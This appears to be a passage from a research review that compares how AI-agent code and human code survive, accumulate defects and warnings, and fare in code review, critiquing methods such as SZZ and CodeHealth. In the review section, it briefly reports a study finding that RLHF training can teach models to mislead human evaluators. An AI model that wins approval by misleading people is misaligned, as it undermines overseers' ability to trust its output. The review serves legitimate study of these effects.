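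Including third-party and generated files in the analysis has an even larger effect, making human code look short-lived. Human PRs contained 96% of the lines in those files, most of them in one bundled file. Tools rewrite such files wholesale, regardless of how well anyone codes.

### Why lines from one project are not independent

If every line is treated as an independent observation, 15 of the 22 cross-repository specifications show that developers modify Devin's code sooner than human code, but only 3 do if standard errors are clustered by repository.

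One commit in the lingo.dev project restyled some PHP code to satisfy an automatic check, changing 128 lines that Devin had written. A model that assumes each line changes independently counts these as 128 separate pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last. But all 128 changes came from a single formatting decision, which developers on another project might not have made.

Clustering bases the uncertainty on how much results differ from one repository to the next. For Devin, the standard error of the log hazard ratio rises from 0.008 to 0.38. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so the roughly 466,000 lines in this comparison are worth

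$$466{,}000 \times \left(\frac{0.008}{0.38}\right)^2 \approx 200$$

independent ones, about as many as there are repositories. The 95% interval widens from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89.

Even three significant results out of 22 could be luck. When the researchers shuffled the author labels among the PRs 500 times and repeated the whole analysis each time, 35% of the shuffles produced at least three. Within repositories, none of the 22 specifications shows a difference for Devin. But only 31 repositories contain both Devin's code and human code, so the researchers could reliably detect a difference only if the hazard for Devin's code were less than a third of the hazard for human code or more than three times as high.

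The result for the human-supervised agents is more consistent. With clustered standard errors, developers modified the agents' code significantly later than human code in 13 of the 22 cross-repository specifications and 11 of the 22 within-repository ones. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles matched either count. Of the 44 hazard ratios, 42 are below 1, which means the agents' code tended to be modified later.

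Copilot accounts for most of this. Its lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 (interval 0.46 to 0.95) compared with human lines in the same 53 repositories, while the intervals for the other three agents all include 1. One possible reason is that Copilot writes better code. Another is that developers often give it well-defined jobs. About half of its PRs in the Popescu sample were linked to an issue, compared with 8% of human PRs. Copilot's PRs also received more human reviews than any other agent's in Kraishan's data, an average of 3.6 each, so reviewers may have caught problems that would otherwise have needed changes later.

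Based on their results, Rahman and colleagues propose a ten-point checklist for future studies. They recommend tracking each line rather than its position, removing third-party and generated files, reporting results both per line and per PR, comparing code within repositories, and clustering errors by repository. They also recommend stating the smallest effect the study could have detected and publishing a specification curve instead of one result. They re-ran approximations of the five published designs on their own data and reproduced several of the findings. But when they compared code within repositories, they no longer found the differences between agents that Popescu and colleagues and Kraishan had reported, except that Copilot's code still survived longer.

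### Working out why someone changed the code

Changing a line to fix a bug is different evidence about quality from changing it to add a feature. Studies usually infer the reason from words in the commit message. The lingo.dev message began with "fix:", so keyword rules classed the restyling as a bug fix. In the team's earlier study, one version of the rules matched parts of words, so it found the security keyword "auth" inside "Co-authored-by", the line that agents add to their commits. This error made agent code appear to receive far more preventive maintenance.

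One of the researchers labelled 618 commits by hand. Keyword rules agreed poorly with those labels (kappa of 0.38), while LLM classifiers reached 0.69 to 0.72. Two human raters agreed at 0.68, so the LLMs did about as well as a second person. Developers appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons than human code only when the keyword rules classified the commits. After correction for the LLMs' errors, bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits modifying each group's code, whether Devin, the supervised agents or people wrote it.

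This weakens Xia and Miller's finding on corrections but doesn't overturn it. On the Rahman data, the corrective hazard ratio was 0.68 with keyword-first labels and 1.37 with LLM labels, and neither was statistically significant. The LLM labels are better, and their estimate is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Xia and Miller's own classifier, which used rules first and an LLM for unclear cases, also agreed with human labels much better than these keyword rules did, with a kappa of 0.94 on 100 commits. Agent code may well need somewhat more fixing, but the size of the difference is unsettled.

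People made most of the later changes to agent-written code. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later commits to agent-created files, and Rahman and colleagues put the human share of all later modifications at 87.7%. When an agent did change agent code, it was nearly always the one that had written it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that opened a PR also made 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent PRs, but that figure covers only quick repairs. Borg and colleagues' concern that people must remain able to change code by hand therefore fits what people were doing in this period.

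### Reasons a line stays unmodified

Good code may survive because nobody needs to repair it. Code also survives when nobody uses it or when developers are afraid to change it. Sawada and colleagues raise both possibilities for the agent files in their study, which received about half as many commits as human files in their first month. Nobody changed ArgoUML's product code for ten years, so its survival rate over that decade would have been almost perfect, however experts rated its files.

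Code can even survive longer because it is badly designed. If an agent copies a validation rule into a second file, a developer may later fix a bug in the original without knowing about the copy. The original line then counts as modified, while the faulty copy counts as surviving until the developer finds it.

But useful code also attracts changes. In Sawada and colleagues' sample, 21.8% of commits to agent-written files added features, compared with 15.1% for human-written files. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of commits to agent-written files and 16.8% of commits to human-written files. Sawada and colleagues suspect that agents' first versions often missed requirements. But developers might also keep extending a file because it is a good foundation, and a count of commits can't show which explanation is right. Some changes are also trivial, such as the 18.8% of content changes in Rahman and colleagues'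 data that affected only whitespace.

Looking at a single project can mislead, because developers modify more of the AI-written code in some projects and more of the human-written code in others. In wandb/weave, developers modified 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2% of the human-written lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, they modified 73.3% of the agents' lines and 1.3% of the human-written lines.

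### Connecting survival to taste

None of these studies tests whether code that reviewers considered well designed lasted longer or was easier to change. Kraishan measured both code features, such as nesting depth, and later reverts, but compared agents on each measure without checking whether those features predicted reverts. All the studies of survival also start with merged code, so they leave out the patches that maintainers rejected.

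For code survival to be evidence of taste, a study would need a judgment of each patch made when it was merged. Experts could rate the patch without knowing who wrote it, or a structural probe could check it for a known design mistake. The researchers would then compare patches of similar size and purpose within one repository. They would also need usage data, or a record of later feature requests that affected the code, to estimate how often each piece had a chance to cause trouble. A line that survived twenty changes to the module around it is much better evidence of good design than a line in a module that nobody edited.

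The outcome measured should be the effort each later change took. Git records how many files a developer had to edit, which would reveal change amplification, and review records show how many rounds of correction followed. In the `LOG_WARNING()` example, both patches would survive equally well until someone redirected the warnings, and they would differ only in how many edits that change required.

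## Defects, technical debt and the cost of refactoring

Whether a line of code survives doesn't measure how much work it caused. A quality score is useful to the people who pay for software if it predicts how many bugs they will have to fix, how slowly later changes will go, or how much work a clean-up will take. Bugs seem the easiest of these to count, but attributing them to a particular author or coding style requires working out which change introduced each one.

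### Tracing a bug to the commit that caused it

Most researchers use SZZ, a method named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. It has three steps:

1. Match commits to bug reports, to find the commits that fixed bugs.
2. For each line that a fix deleted or changed, use `git blame` or a similar command to find the last commit that touched it.
3. Discard most commits made after someone had reported the bug, since they are unlikely to have caused it.

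The commits that remain are the suspects. The weak point is step 2, which assumes that a fix changes the faulty line. Suppose the `shipping_fee` function had gone live without its check for downloads, and a developer then added it:

```diff
 def shipping_fee(order):
+    if order.is_digital:
+        return 0
     if order.total >= FREE_SHIPPING_MINIMUM:
         return 0
```

This fix deletes nothing, so there is no old line to trace. Researchers call such cases ghost commits. When a fix does change a line, the most recent change to that line may only have re-indented it, and the original method would flag that change. Later variants try to skip merges, refactorings, and changes to comments and formatting.

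Step 1 has errors too. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Herbold and colleagues, who found that half of the commits SZZ identified as bug fixes were not bug fixes, because people had filed improvements and other requests as bugs. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

Testing step 2 requires cases where the true cause is known. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, searched 19.6 million commits for messages in which a developer named the commit that had introduced the bug, and confirmed 1,930 of them by hand. On a subset of 1,115, the basic method found 69% of the commits that had introduced bugs, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had done so. Keeping only the most recent flagged commit for each bug raised the share of flagged commits that were correct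 to 66%, but lowered the share of bug-introducing commits found to 57%.

Since 2013, Linux developers have labelled their bug fixes with the commit that introduced the bug. Lyu, Kang and colleagues used 76,046 of these pairs to test six variants of SZZ, an algorithm that uses `git blame` to trace a fix back to the commit at fault. All six scored between 40% and 60% on both precision and recall. Ghost commits, which SZZ cannot trace, made up 17.47% of the fixes. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSZZ* that the cause was in a different file in another 7.2% of cases, so `git blame` cannot trace nearly a quarter of the bugs.

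In one of those Linux bugs, a developer changed a constant that several files shared. Each file then needed a matching unit conversion, but the developer missed one. The fix added the conversion to that file, which the first developer had never touched. This is change amplification, which Ousterhout says is a sign of complex design. SZZ cannot trace this bug, so the method is weak on one kind of bug that poor design ought to produce.

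Tracing errors also make authors look more alike than they are. Suppose agents and people make the same number of commits, and the agents introduce 100 bugs while the people introduce 50. With the basic method's error rates and evenly spread false positives, SZZ would flag about 150 agent commits and 115 human ones, making a twofold difference look like a 30% difference. If the false positives aren't spread evenly, perhaps because agents reformat more lines, the measured difference could be too large or too small.

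Tracing bugs to the commits that introduced them has recently improved a good deal. On a sample of the Linux data, *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.54 for the 2005 method, 0.64 for the best method of 2025 and 0.81 for an LLM agent. The agent picks short search strings out of the fix and its commit message, searches the earlier commits for them, and reads the matches. Older defect studies didn't have this option, and Rosa and colleagues noted in 2021 that many researchers, even recent ones, still used the 2005 method.

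### Code Red

A simpler approach is to count bugs by the file they affected and ignore who introduced them. *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) did this for 39 private codebases from customers of CodeScene, the company behind the CodeHealth score. The data cover 30,737 files in 14 languages over 6 to 12 months. CodeScene calls a file healthy if it scores at least 8 out of 10, and puts it on alert if it scores below 4.

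Their measure of time runs from when a developer marks a task "In progress" in Jira, a task tracker, to the last commit that mentions the task. This is elapsed time, so it presumably includes nights, weekends and interruptions. The table converts the published minutes into 24-hour days.

| | Healthy | Warning | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 27,352 | 3,035 | 350 |
| Defects per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
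| Average time per task | 5.4 days | 9.7 days | 12.2 days |
| Average of each file's longest task | 10.5 days | 23.6 days | 90.2 days |

Tornhill and Borg conclude that low-quality code has 15 times as many defects as high-quality code, takes 124% longer to work on, and has maximum task times nine times as long. The study found these large differences across a varied set of commercial projects. It doesn't establish that the bad code caused them, although people often quote the figures as the effects of bad code.

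Code Red compares raw defect counts per file, without adjusting for file length. Long files have more code that could contain bugs, and they also tend to get low CodeHealth scores. On the expert-rated Java files, a plain line count separated good files from bad ones about as well as CodeHealth did. If the alert files in Code Red were ten times as long as the healthy ones, they would have only 1.5 times as many defects per line. The paper doesn't give average lengths for the three groups, so readers can't adjust for length.

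Frequency of change is a second problem. Developers are more likely to introduce a bug, or notice an old one, in a file they edit every week than in one they edit once a year. Edits also tend to make files longer and messier. An important file that changes often could therefore have a low score and many defects even if neither caused the other. Tornhill and Borg acknowledge that the causation could also run the other way, with repeated bug fixes lowering code quality.

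The ninefold figure is the most vulnerable to this problem, because the maximum of many numbers is usually larger than the maximum of a few. If tasks in two files take equally long on average, but one file has had twenty tasks and the other has had only two, the longest task will probably be in the busier file. The average time per task doesn't have this problem, though harder tasks may tend to involve more complicated files.

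Tornhill and Borg checked one alternative to CodeHealth, the number of lines added. Its correlation with the time tasks took was only 0.13, compared with −0.58 for CodeHealth. But lines added measures the size of the change, not the size of the file, and the check covered time rather than defects. The −0.58 is also hard to reconcile with the main result. It would mean that CodeHealth explains about a third of the variation in task time, but the published test statistic implies that the three health categories explain about 5%. Grouping scores into categories loses some information, though probably not that much.

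When a commit changes several files, the study counts the full time for each one, so a healthy file edited alongside a bad one looks slow too. Because of this error, the true difference between healthy and bad files could be larger than the measured one.

Even if the averages are right, most defects were outside the files on alert. Multiplying the averages by the number of files gives about 6,800 defects in healthy files and 1,300 in files on alert. The alert files held 12% of the defects in about 1% of the files, so they are a sensible place to look first.

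Tornhill's company sells the metric, and its customers supplied the data. The selection criteria are confidential. Tornhill and Borg published the anonymised data and their analysis, so others can at least check the calculations.

Results for SonarQube, the rival checker, are much weaker. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults* (Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi, 2019) found a small association between some of the checker's warnings and faults in 33 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation. Tornhill and Borg also cite an earlier study that found no evidence that SonarQube's warnings affected how long tasks took from request to completion. They argue that CodeHealth is a better measure, and that development time is a better outcome than total time, which includes waiting in a queue. Both explanations are plausible, but CodeHealth's larger association might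 also shrink after adjustment for size, as the associations did for the older design metrics that El Emam and colleagues studied.

### From warnings to hours

SonarQube estimates a repair time for each problem it reports. Depending on the rule, the estimate is either constant or rises with the size of the problem. *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020) gives the example of a complexity rule that allows 5 minutes plus 1 minute for each point above the limit. With a limit of 15, a function that scores 25 gets an estimate of 15 minutes. SonarQube calls the sum of these estimates the project's technical debt.

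SonarQube's maintainability rating, which did so badly against the expert labels, assumes that code costs 30 minutes a line to write:

$$\text{debt ratio} = \frac{\text{estimated repair minutes}}{30 \times \text{lines of code}}$$

In a 300-line file, that one complex function gives a ratio of 15/9,000, or about 0.2%. In a five-line class, half an hour of repairs gives a ratio of 20%.

*On the Diffuseness of Technical Debt Items and Accuracy of Remediation Time* (Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues, 2020) compared the estimated repair times with the time real repairs took. In the study, 81 final-year students in Italy fixed 3,636 warnings in 21 open-source Java projects. They recorded their time in the commit message, including time spent understanding the code but not running tests. Only 23% of the estimates were within 25% of the recorded time, and 35% were within 50%.

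Most of SonarQube's estimates were too high, and repairs took about 30% less time than estimated on average. The gap grew with the estimate, from 20% for repairs estimated at up to 10 minutes to 56% for those estimated at 20 to 30 minutes. The paper's formula divides each error by the actual time, but its results make sense only if the researchers divided by the estimate.

Across 160 repairs, students took about 32% longer to fix violations of the complexity rule than SonarQube estimated. This was the largest underestimate among the 20 rules whose violations they fixed most often. Deleting commented-out code took them 56% less time than estimated. A developer can delete such code almost without reading it, but has to understand a complex function and decide how to divide it. SonarQube therefore underestimated the time needed for the common repair that most clearly requires design judgment.

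A second experiment found even larger overestimates of repair time. In *How long do Junior Developers take to Remove Technical Debt Items?* (Lenarduzzi, Mandić and colleagues, 2020), 185 students in Finland and Serbia repaired projects they had written themselves. Most repairs took half the estimated time or less, and some took a twentieth. But in the Finnish projects, 19 of the 104 kinds of warning that students fixed took longer to fix than estimated, although the abstract says that no repair took more than half the estimated time.

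Students working on their own recent code don't need long to understand it, so their times may underestimate how long an engineer would need on an inherited ten-year-old system. An experienced engineer might fix a small warning faster than a student would, but think longer about a structural one. Even if an estimate gets the number of minutes wrong, it can still rank files usefully, as SonarQube's repair times partly did on the expert-rated files.

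The bigger difficulty is that SonarQube's total measures the time needed to repair problems, not what a team loses by leaving them alone. In the language of debt, repair time is the principal and the extra work on every later change is the interest, a distinction Tornhill and Borg also make. A function that would take two days to clean up adds no work if nobody edits it again, while a misleading name that takes a minute to fix could waste an hour of every new developer's time. A manager can't tell from the total which of the two to fix first.

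### Warnings and failures in AI-written code

Studies of AI-written code often describe their results as debt, whether they counted tool warnings or failures. Kraishan measured both on the same pull requests, counting a failure when a project reverted (undid) a change. The revert rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate of 11.5%. Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from the human rate, one higher and one lower.

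These figures measure failed pull requests only indirectly. Kraishan looked at commits to each pull request's most-changed file over the next 90 days and searched their messages for signs of a revert. This method misses bad code that a developer rewrites without calling it a revert, and it could count the reversal of someone else's change to the same file. A project may also revert sound code because its plans have changed.

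Kraishan counted warnings by searching the added lines for text patterns associated with security problems, such as passwords written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. An early version of one pattern also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated its count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

The agents ranked differently on security warnings than on reverts, and the warning rates would have predicted the revert rates poorly. Claude Code had by far the highest share of pull requests with a security warning, at 9.5%, and Cursor had the lowest, at 1.6%, but projects reverted both agents' work about as often as human work. Five agents are too few for a firm conclusion, and Claude Code's pull requests were much larger, which gave them more chances to contain a warning.

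The largest count of warnings is in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which covers 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The researchers ran code checkers on the files before and after each commit, and counted a warning as new if it was on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 new warnings, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% concerned correctness and 4.7% concerned security.

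Those warnings came from only 9.1% of the commits, which averaged 17.5 warnings each. The AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they added. But they added more correctness and security warnings than they removed, with about 1.5 security warnings added for each one removed.

Some of the warnings did correspond to failures. In Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, Devin wrote a call that passed an undefined variable, `cache`, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Undefined names account for 82% of the correctness warnings. But the most common warning overall was for code that catches errors too broadly, which may hide a serious fault or may never matter. Two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand and judged about 86% to be real issues, though a real issue hasn't necessarily caused a failure.

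In the latest version of the code, 22.7% of the warnings were still present. One is in a search tool where Devin left out the timeout on a network request in December 2024, the same omission that Calçado used as an example. The share remaining was similar for old and new warnings, at 22.8% for those more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If teams were fixing warnings at a steady pace, a much smaller share of the old ones should be left. Perhaps developers fix what they notice in the first days and forget the rest.

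The method could also produce part of that pattern. Liu and colleagues collected commits from every branch of a repository but checked only its latest revision for surviving warnings, so a warning on an unmerged branch may count as resolved. A warning in a deleted file also counts as resolved. They chose not to compare AI commits with human ones because people who use AI often leave no trace of it in the commit history. That decision is defensible, but without the comparison readers can't tell whether 22.7% is high.

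Liu and colleagues also summarise a study by Hao He and colleagues that does include a comparison group. It covers 807 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, using difference-in-differences. If complexity rises by 15% in projects that adopt a tool, and by 5% over the same months in similar projects that don't, the tool's estimated effect is the remaining 10 points. This removes trends that affect both groups, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the tool. That assumption would fail if teams adopted Cursor because they were about to build something ambitious.

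He et al. found that adopting Cursor brought a temporary gain in speed and a lasting rise in code complexity. Technical debt should produce this pattern, since early gains disappear as the code gets harder to work on. But the same pattern would appear if teams used Cursor heavily for a few weeks and then less, while the complexity they had added remained. The complexity measure is a score computed from the code, not a count of failures. Speed more directly reflects the burden on a team, but the researchers identified adopters by signs such as Cursor's configuration files and couldn't tell which commits Cursor had helped to write.

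*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* is a registered report, a plan that researchers publish before they collect their data, so it has no results yet, although its title states a conclusion. Coppola and colleagues will take issues that developers resolved before 2021, have agents resolve them again from the same starting point, and compare the two versions. Using the same issues would remove much of the doubt about whether differences arise because agents and developers get different tasks. But they plan to measure debt with SonarQube, CodeScene and a third analyser, so even a clear result would show a difference in scores without showing whether it makes more work for developers.

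### If rewriting becomes cheap

These costs matter less if a team can easily replace bad code, and coding agents can now produce very large amounts of code. Liu and colleagues cite a C compiler in one of Anthropic's repositories, to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks. Some people conclude that maintainability no longer deserves much attention, because an agent can rewrite a module when it becomes hard to work with.

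The argument is stronger than it may sound. Suppose a poor design adds $k$ hours to each of the next $n$ changes, and a replacement costs $R$ hours. A team that could foresee this would either put up with the design or replace it at once, whichever was cheaper:

$$\text{loss} = \min(nk,\; R)$$

If a design adds two hours to each of 50 changes and a rewrite takes 200 hours, the team should keep the design and lose 100 hours. If an agent cuts the rewrite to 10 hours, the team can rewrite the design and lose at most 10. Ousterhout argued for judging designs early because complexity is extremely hard to remove later, but that would no longer be true if the rewrite time $R$ were low enough.

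But $R$ includes the work of checking that the new code does what the old code did. This is relatively easy for a C compiler, because the language has a written standard and there are many existing programs to test it on. For much business software, the only complete description of its behaviour is the code itself. Even when agents in the CodeThread experiment rewrote single functions, they sometimes changed behaviour in ways that only later tests caught. Messy code is probably harder to check, since it is harder to tell which of its oddities somebody depends on.

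If a missing check has already exposed customers' data, rewriting the module later won't undo the harm. Rewriting also makes it harder to find where a bug came from. `git blame` will attribute every line to the commit that replaced the module, so if the agent copied an old bug into the new code, SZZ will trace that bug to the rewrite.

Agents may also benefit from good structure. In MaintainBench, the same model had more success adapting programs that came from a system with a planning stage. In SlopCodeBench, however, agents with cleaner code didn't pass more of the later checkpoints. The value of $k$ for an agent is therefore uncertain and could well differ from the value for a person.

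Finally, someone has to choose the new design. When agents in CodeTaste had to find a refactoring on their own, they rarely chose the same one as the original developers, whose choice may not have been the best. But a team that asks for a rewrite without saying what was wrong with the structure may get the same structure back. It will then have spent $R$ and still incur $k$ on every change.

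## Whether polished code misleads reviewers

A reviewer who catches a bad structure before the merge spares the team all the problems it would cause later. Many engineers worry that AI makes bad structures harder to catch, because agent code tends to look polished, with tidy formatting, fluent comments and a confident description, regardless of its quality.

Reviewers can also misjudge code because they react to the author's name, or because they are tired or rushed. A team that adopts coding agents gets patches that carry an AI label, look neat and arrive in large numbers. If its reviewers then miss more bad designs, the team can't tell from the project's history whether the label, the neatness or the workload was the cause. An experiment can change one of these and keep the others fixed, and the best experimental evidence is about the label.

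### Who is named as the author

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomly chose whether the author appeared as a junior (Level 1) or a Principal engineer, and whether the commit message said the author had used AI.

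The author's job title affected ratings of both the code and the author, but the AI label had no detectable effect on either. On a standardised scale, the senior title raised ratings of the code by 0.15 and of the author's competence by 0.18. The AI label lowered the competence rating by only 0.03. Engineers rated identical code as less readable and less secure when it appeared under a junior title.

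Earlier studies, which Butler and colleagues summarise, had found that people judged work or workers more harshly when AI was involved. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on various kinds of work and found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even when they had used it only for proofreading. Huang and colleagues found that software engineers more often rejected patches labelled as machine-written, though their study predates large language models and presented the machine as working alone. Gai and colleagues found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations.

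Differences in AI adoption may explain why the Chinese and Microsoft results differ. In the Chinese study, nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (0.46 standard deviations, against 0.02 for those who had), and only 41% had adopted it. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. If adopters and non-adopters at Microsoft behaved like those in China, the average penalty would be about 0.03 standard deviations, which Microsoft's experiment could not have detected.

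Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the label, which was in the commit message and not highlighted. Butler and colleagues didn't ask each participant whether they had seen it. In a sample of written feedback, 28 of 238 reviews of AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 reviews of the other code. The experiment narrowly rules out an average penalty as large as the Chinese one, but if a fifth of the engineers overlooked the label, a penalty of that size among the rest would still fit the data.

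Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the published outcomes are ratings and the number of comments, not the number of bugs found. A senior title made the code look better, but nobody knows whether it also made engineers miss more bugs. Some participants left no comments, even on code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

The label in this experiment described a person who had used AI as a tool. Reviewers may be more suspicious when an agent seems to have done most of the work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about PRs by people and PRs by AI. About 65% said they start with less trust in AI PRs, and 61% said they require more evidence. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block an AI PR, compared with 19.4% for a human PR.

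These are self-reports, and developers can be wrong about how they review code. In an eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite, every participant looked at the author's picture, but only 2% said they had. Rahman, Alam and colleagues summarise two experiments that measured behaviour and got different results. When Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 participants that a language model had written the code, those participants checked it more in some respects and did better at repairing it. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work, and found no effect of the label. METR avoided the issue by not telling its maintainers where a patch came from.

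### How polish could lower a reviewer's guard

There is a sensible reason to trust neat code. Suppose half of the patches a project receives are well designed, and human contributors polish 80% of their good patches but only 30% of their bad ones. A polished patch is then well designed with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

If an agent polishes every patch but designs only half of them well, a polished patch has only a 50% chance of being well designed. A reviewer who still assumes the chance is 73% will approve too many patches. These figures are invented, but the argument assumes only that polish once took effort and no longer does.

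Training may add to the problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model on signals of human approval can raise approval without making its answers correct more often.

The fullest account of how polish affects code review is a theory built from developers' writing. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. A language model attached short labels to passages, and the researchers used these to build a causal diagram by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links. One link runs from surface plausibility (how clean and idiomatic the code looks) to review depth (how much attention a reviewer gives a change). One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". In the theory, more plausible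 code gets a shallower review, which catches fewer problems.

Under the theory, however, reviewers who are suspicious of AI code read it more closely, catch more problems and take longer. Polished code makes them less suspicious, and seeing a model give different answers from one run to the next makes them more so. An AI label might therefore improve a review by reminding the reviewer to be careful, as it may have done for Tang's participants.

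All of this evidence is opinion, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the theory as proposed rather than validated. Early adopters and companies with something to sell are overrepresented in such writing, and some of the sources may be AI-written. Clean code is also easier to check, so a reviewer might approve it sooner and still find just as many faults. The practitioners in the study tend to attribute the speed to inattention, but we can't tell from review speed alone which explanation is right.

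In Singh and colleagues' experiment, which varied the code's complexity as well as its label, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This is some evidence that the form of code affects developers' ability to reject bad changes. But complexity is different from polish, and polished code may even be simpler.

### Redundant code and friendly comments

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of misplaced trust in real projects. They first measured how often a PR adds a function that does much the same job as an existing one. For example, an agent might write a `delivery_cost` function in a project that already has `shipping_fee`. Ordinary duplication detectors would miss this if the two functions were coded differently.

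Their method uses a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get vectors pointing in similar directions. The redundancy score of a PR is the closest match between any function it adds and any function already in the project:

$$R = \max_{f \in \text{new}} \; \max_{g \in \text{existing}} \cos(\mathbf{v}_f, \mathbf{v}_g)$$

In 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, the average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Cyclomatic complexity and the number of added lines were nearly the same for both, so the usual static metrics would not have shown the difference.

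However, the score is a maximum, so a PR that adds ten functions has more chances of a close match than a PR that adds one. The published averages don't adjust for this. A high score also doesn't prove harmful duplication, since functions that handle parallel cases can resemble each other.

The researchers then ran an emotion classifier on human reviewers' comments from 3,858 PRs in popular Python projects. Comments on agent PRs were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on human PRs showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues suggest that agent code looks plausible, so reviewers become less vigilant and miss the duplication.

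The study didn't test that explanation. The redundancy figures come from one project and the comments from many, so the study doesn't show that reviewers were friendly towards the redundant PRs in particular. Nobody checked whether reviewers had pointed out the duplication in a neutral tone. Reviewers may also have less reason to get angry when the contributor isn't human. The classifier was trained on general English, so it may misread technical remarks.

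The content of reviewers' comments is probably better evidence than their tone. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 54% of the defects people reported in agent code were functional and 9% were logical, compared with 43% and 16% in human code. Agents may make fewer logical mistakes, or their logical mistakes may be harder to see. Review comments record only what somebody noticed, so they can't show which explanation is right.

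### Acceptance and perceived quality

*Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues, 2019), which predates coding agents, found no effect of code smells on whether maintainers accepted a PR. The researchers ran the checker PMD on 36,986 PRs to 28 Java projects, which produced about 4.7 million warnings, and tried to predict acceptance from the warnings with logistic regression and a range of machine-learning methods. If reviewers judged code quality accurately, one might expect PRs with more code smells to be rejected more often.

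PMD has a priority level for code that probably isn't buggy but "flies in the face of standards/style/good taste". The researchers found that warnings of every type had no bearing on whether a pull request was accepted. Yet in a survey they cite, developers named code quality among their most important reasons for accepting one.

The result may mean that reviewers are worse at judging quality than they believe, but it fits at least as well with static warnings being a weak measure of quality, since they also predict maintenance effort poorly. The respondents in that survey counted good documentation and conformity with the project as signs of quality, and many PMD rules concern neither. A maintainer may also accept a flawed PR because the project needs the feature.

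Two studies asked people how good AI code is in vibe coding, where people describe the program they want and judge the result mainly by running it. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 54 professional developers, 54 novices and 54 people who don't develop software. The three groups rated the code's quality similarly. They mostly agreed that it is sometimes well structured and clean. When asked whether it "looks correct but hides deeper problems", they were neutral or mildly agreed.

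The groups acted on these views differently. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. Knowing that polished code can mislead evidently isn't enough to find the fault in a particular file.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), an earlier review by the same researchers, drew on 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. Of 114 remarks about code quality, 68% described the code as fast but flawed, and 19% as fragile or prone to errors. Only one was mainly about code that looks reliable but hides its flaws. People readily recognise that risk when a questionnaire names it, but it doesn't seem to be the first complaint that comes to mind. It would also be the least likely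 complaint to appear, because people who have been misled often don't know it.

Neither study measured the code itself. Survey respondents rated their own programs, so equal ratings from professionals and beginners could describe programs of very different quality. The 2025 review also excluded experienced developers who had supervised the AI critically, so its sources are a poor guide to professional reviewing.

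### Tired and hurried reviewers

There is even less evidence about reviewers' workload and motivation. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that a heavier load makes reviewers skim and also makes them less willing to do the job well. One practitioner in the sample imagines an engineer reviewing 200 AI-generated PRs in a sprint, which often lasts two weeks. Another describes spending 45 minutes on a review. At that rate, 200 reviews would take 150 hours, nearly twice a full-time engineer's working hours in two weeks, so the engineer would have to skim whether or not the code was polished.

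GitHub records don't clearly show that reviewing has got worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agent PRs merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human PRs, about 14%. But a study they cite found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Those reviewers may have grown tired or complacent, or learned that the agent's work was usually sound.

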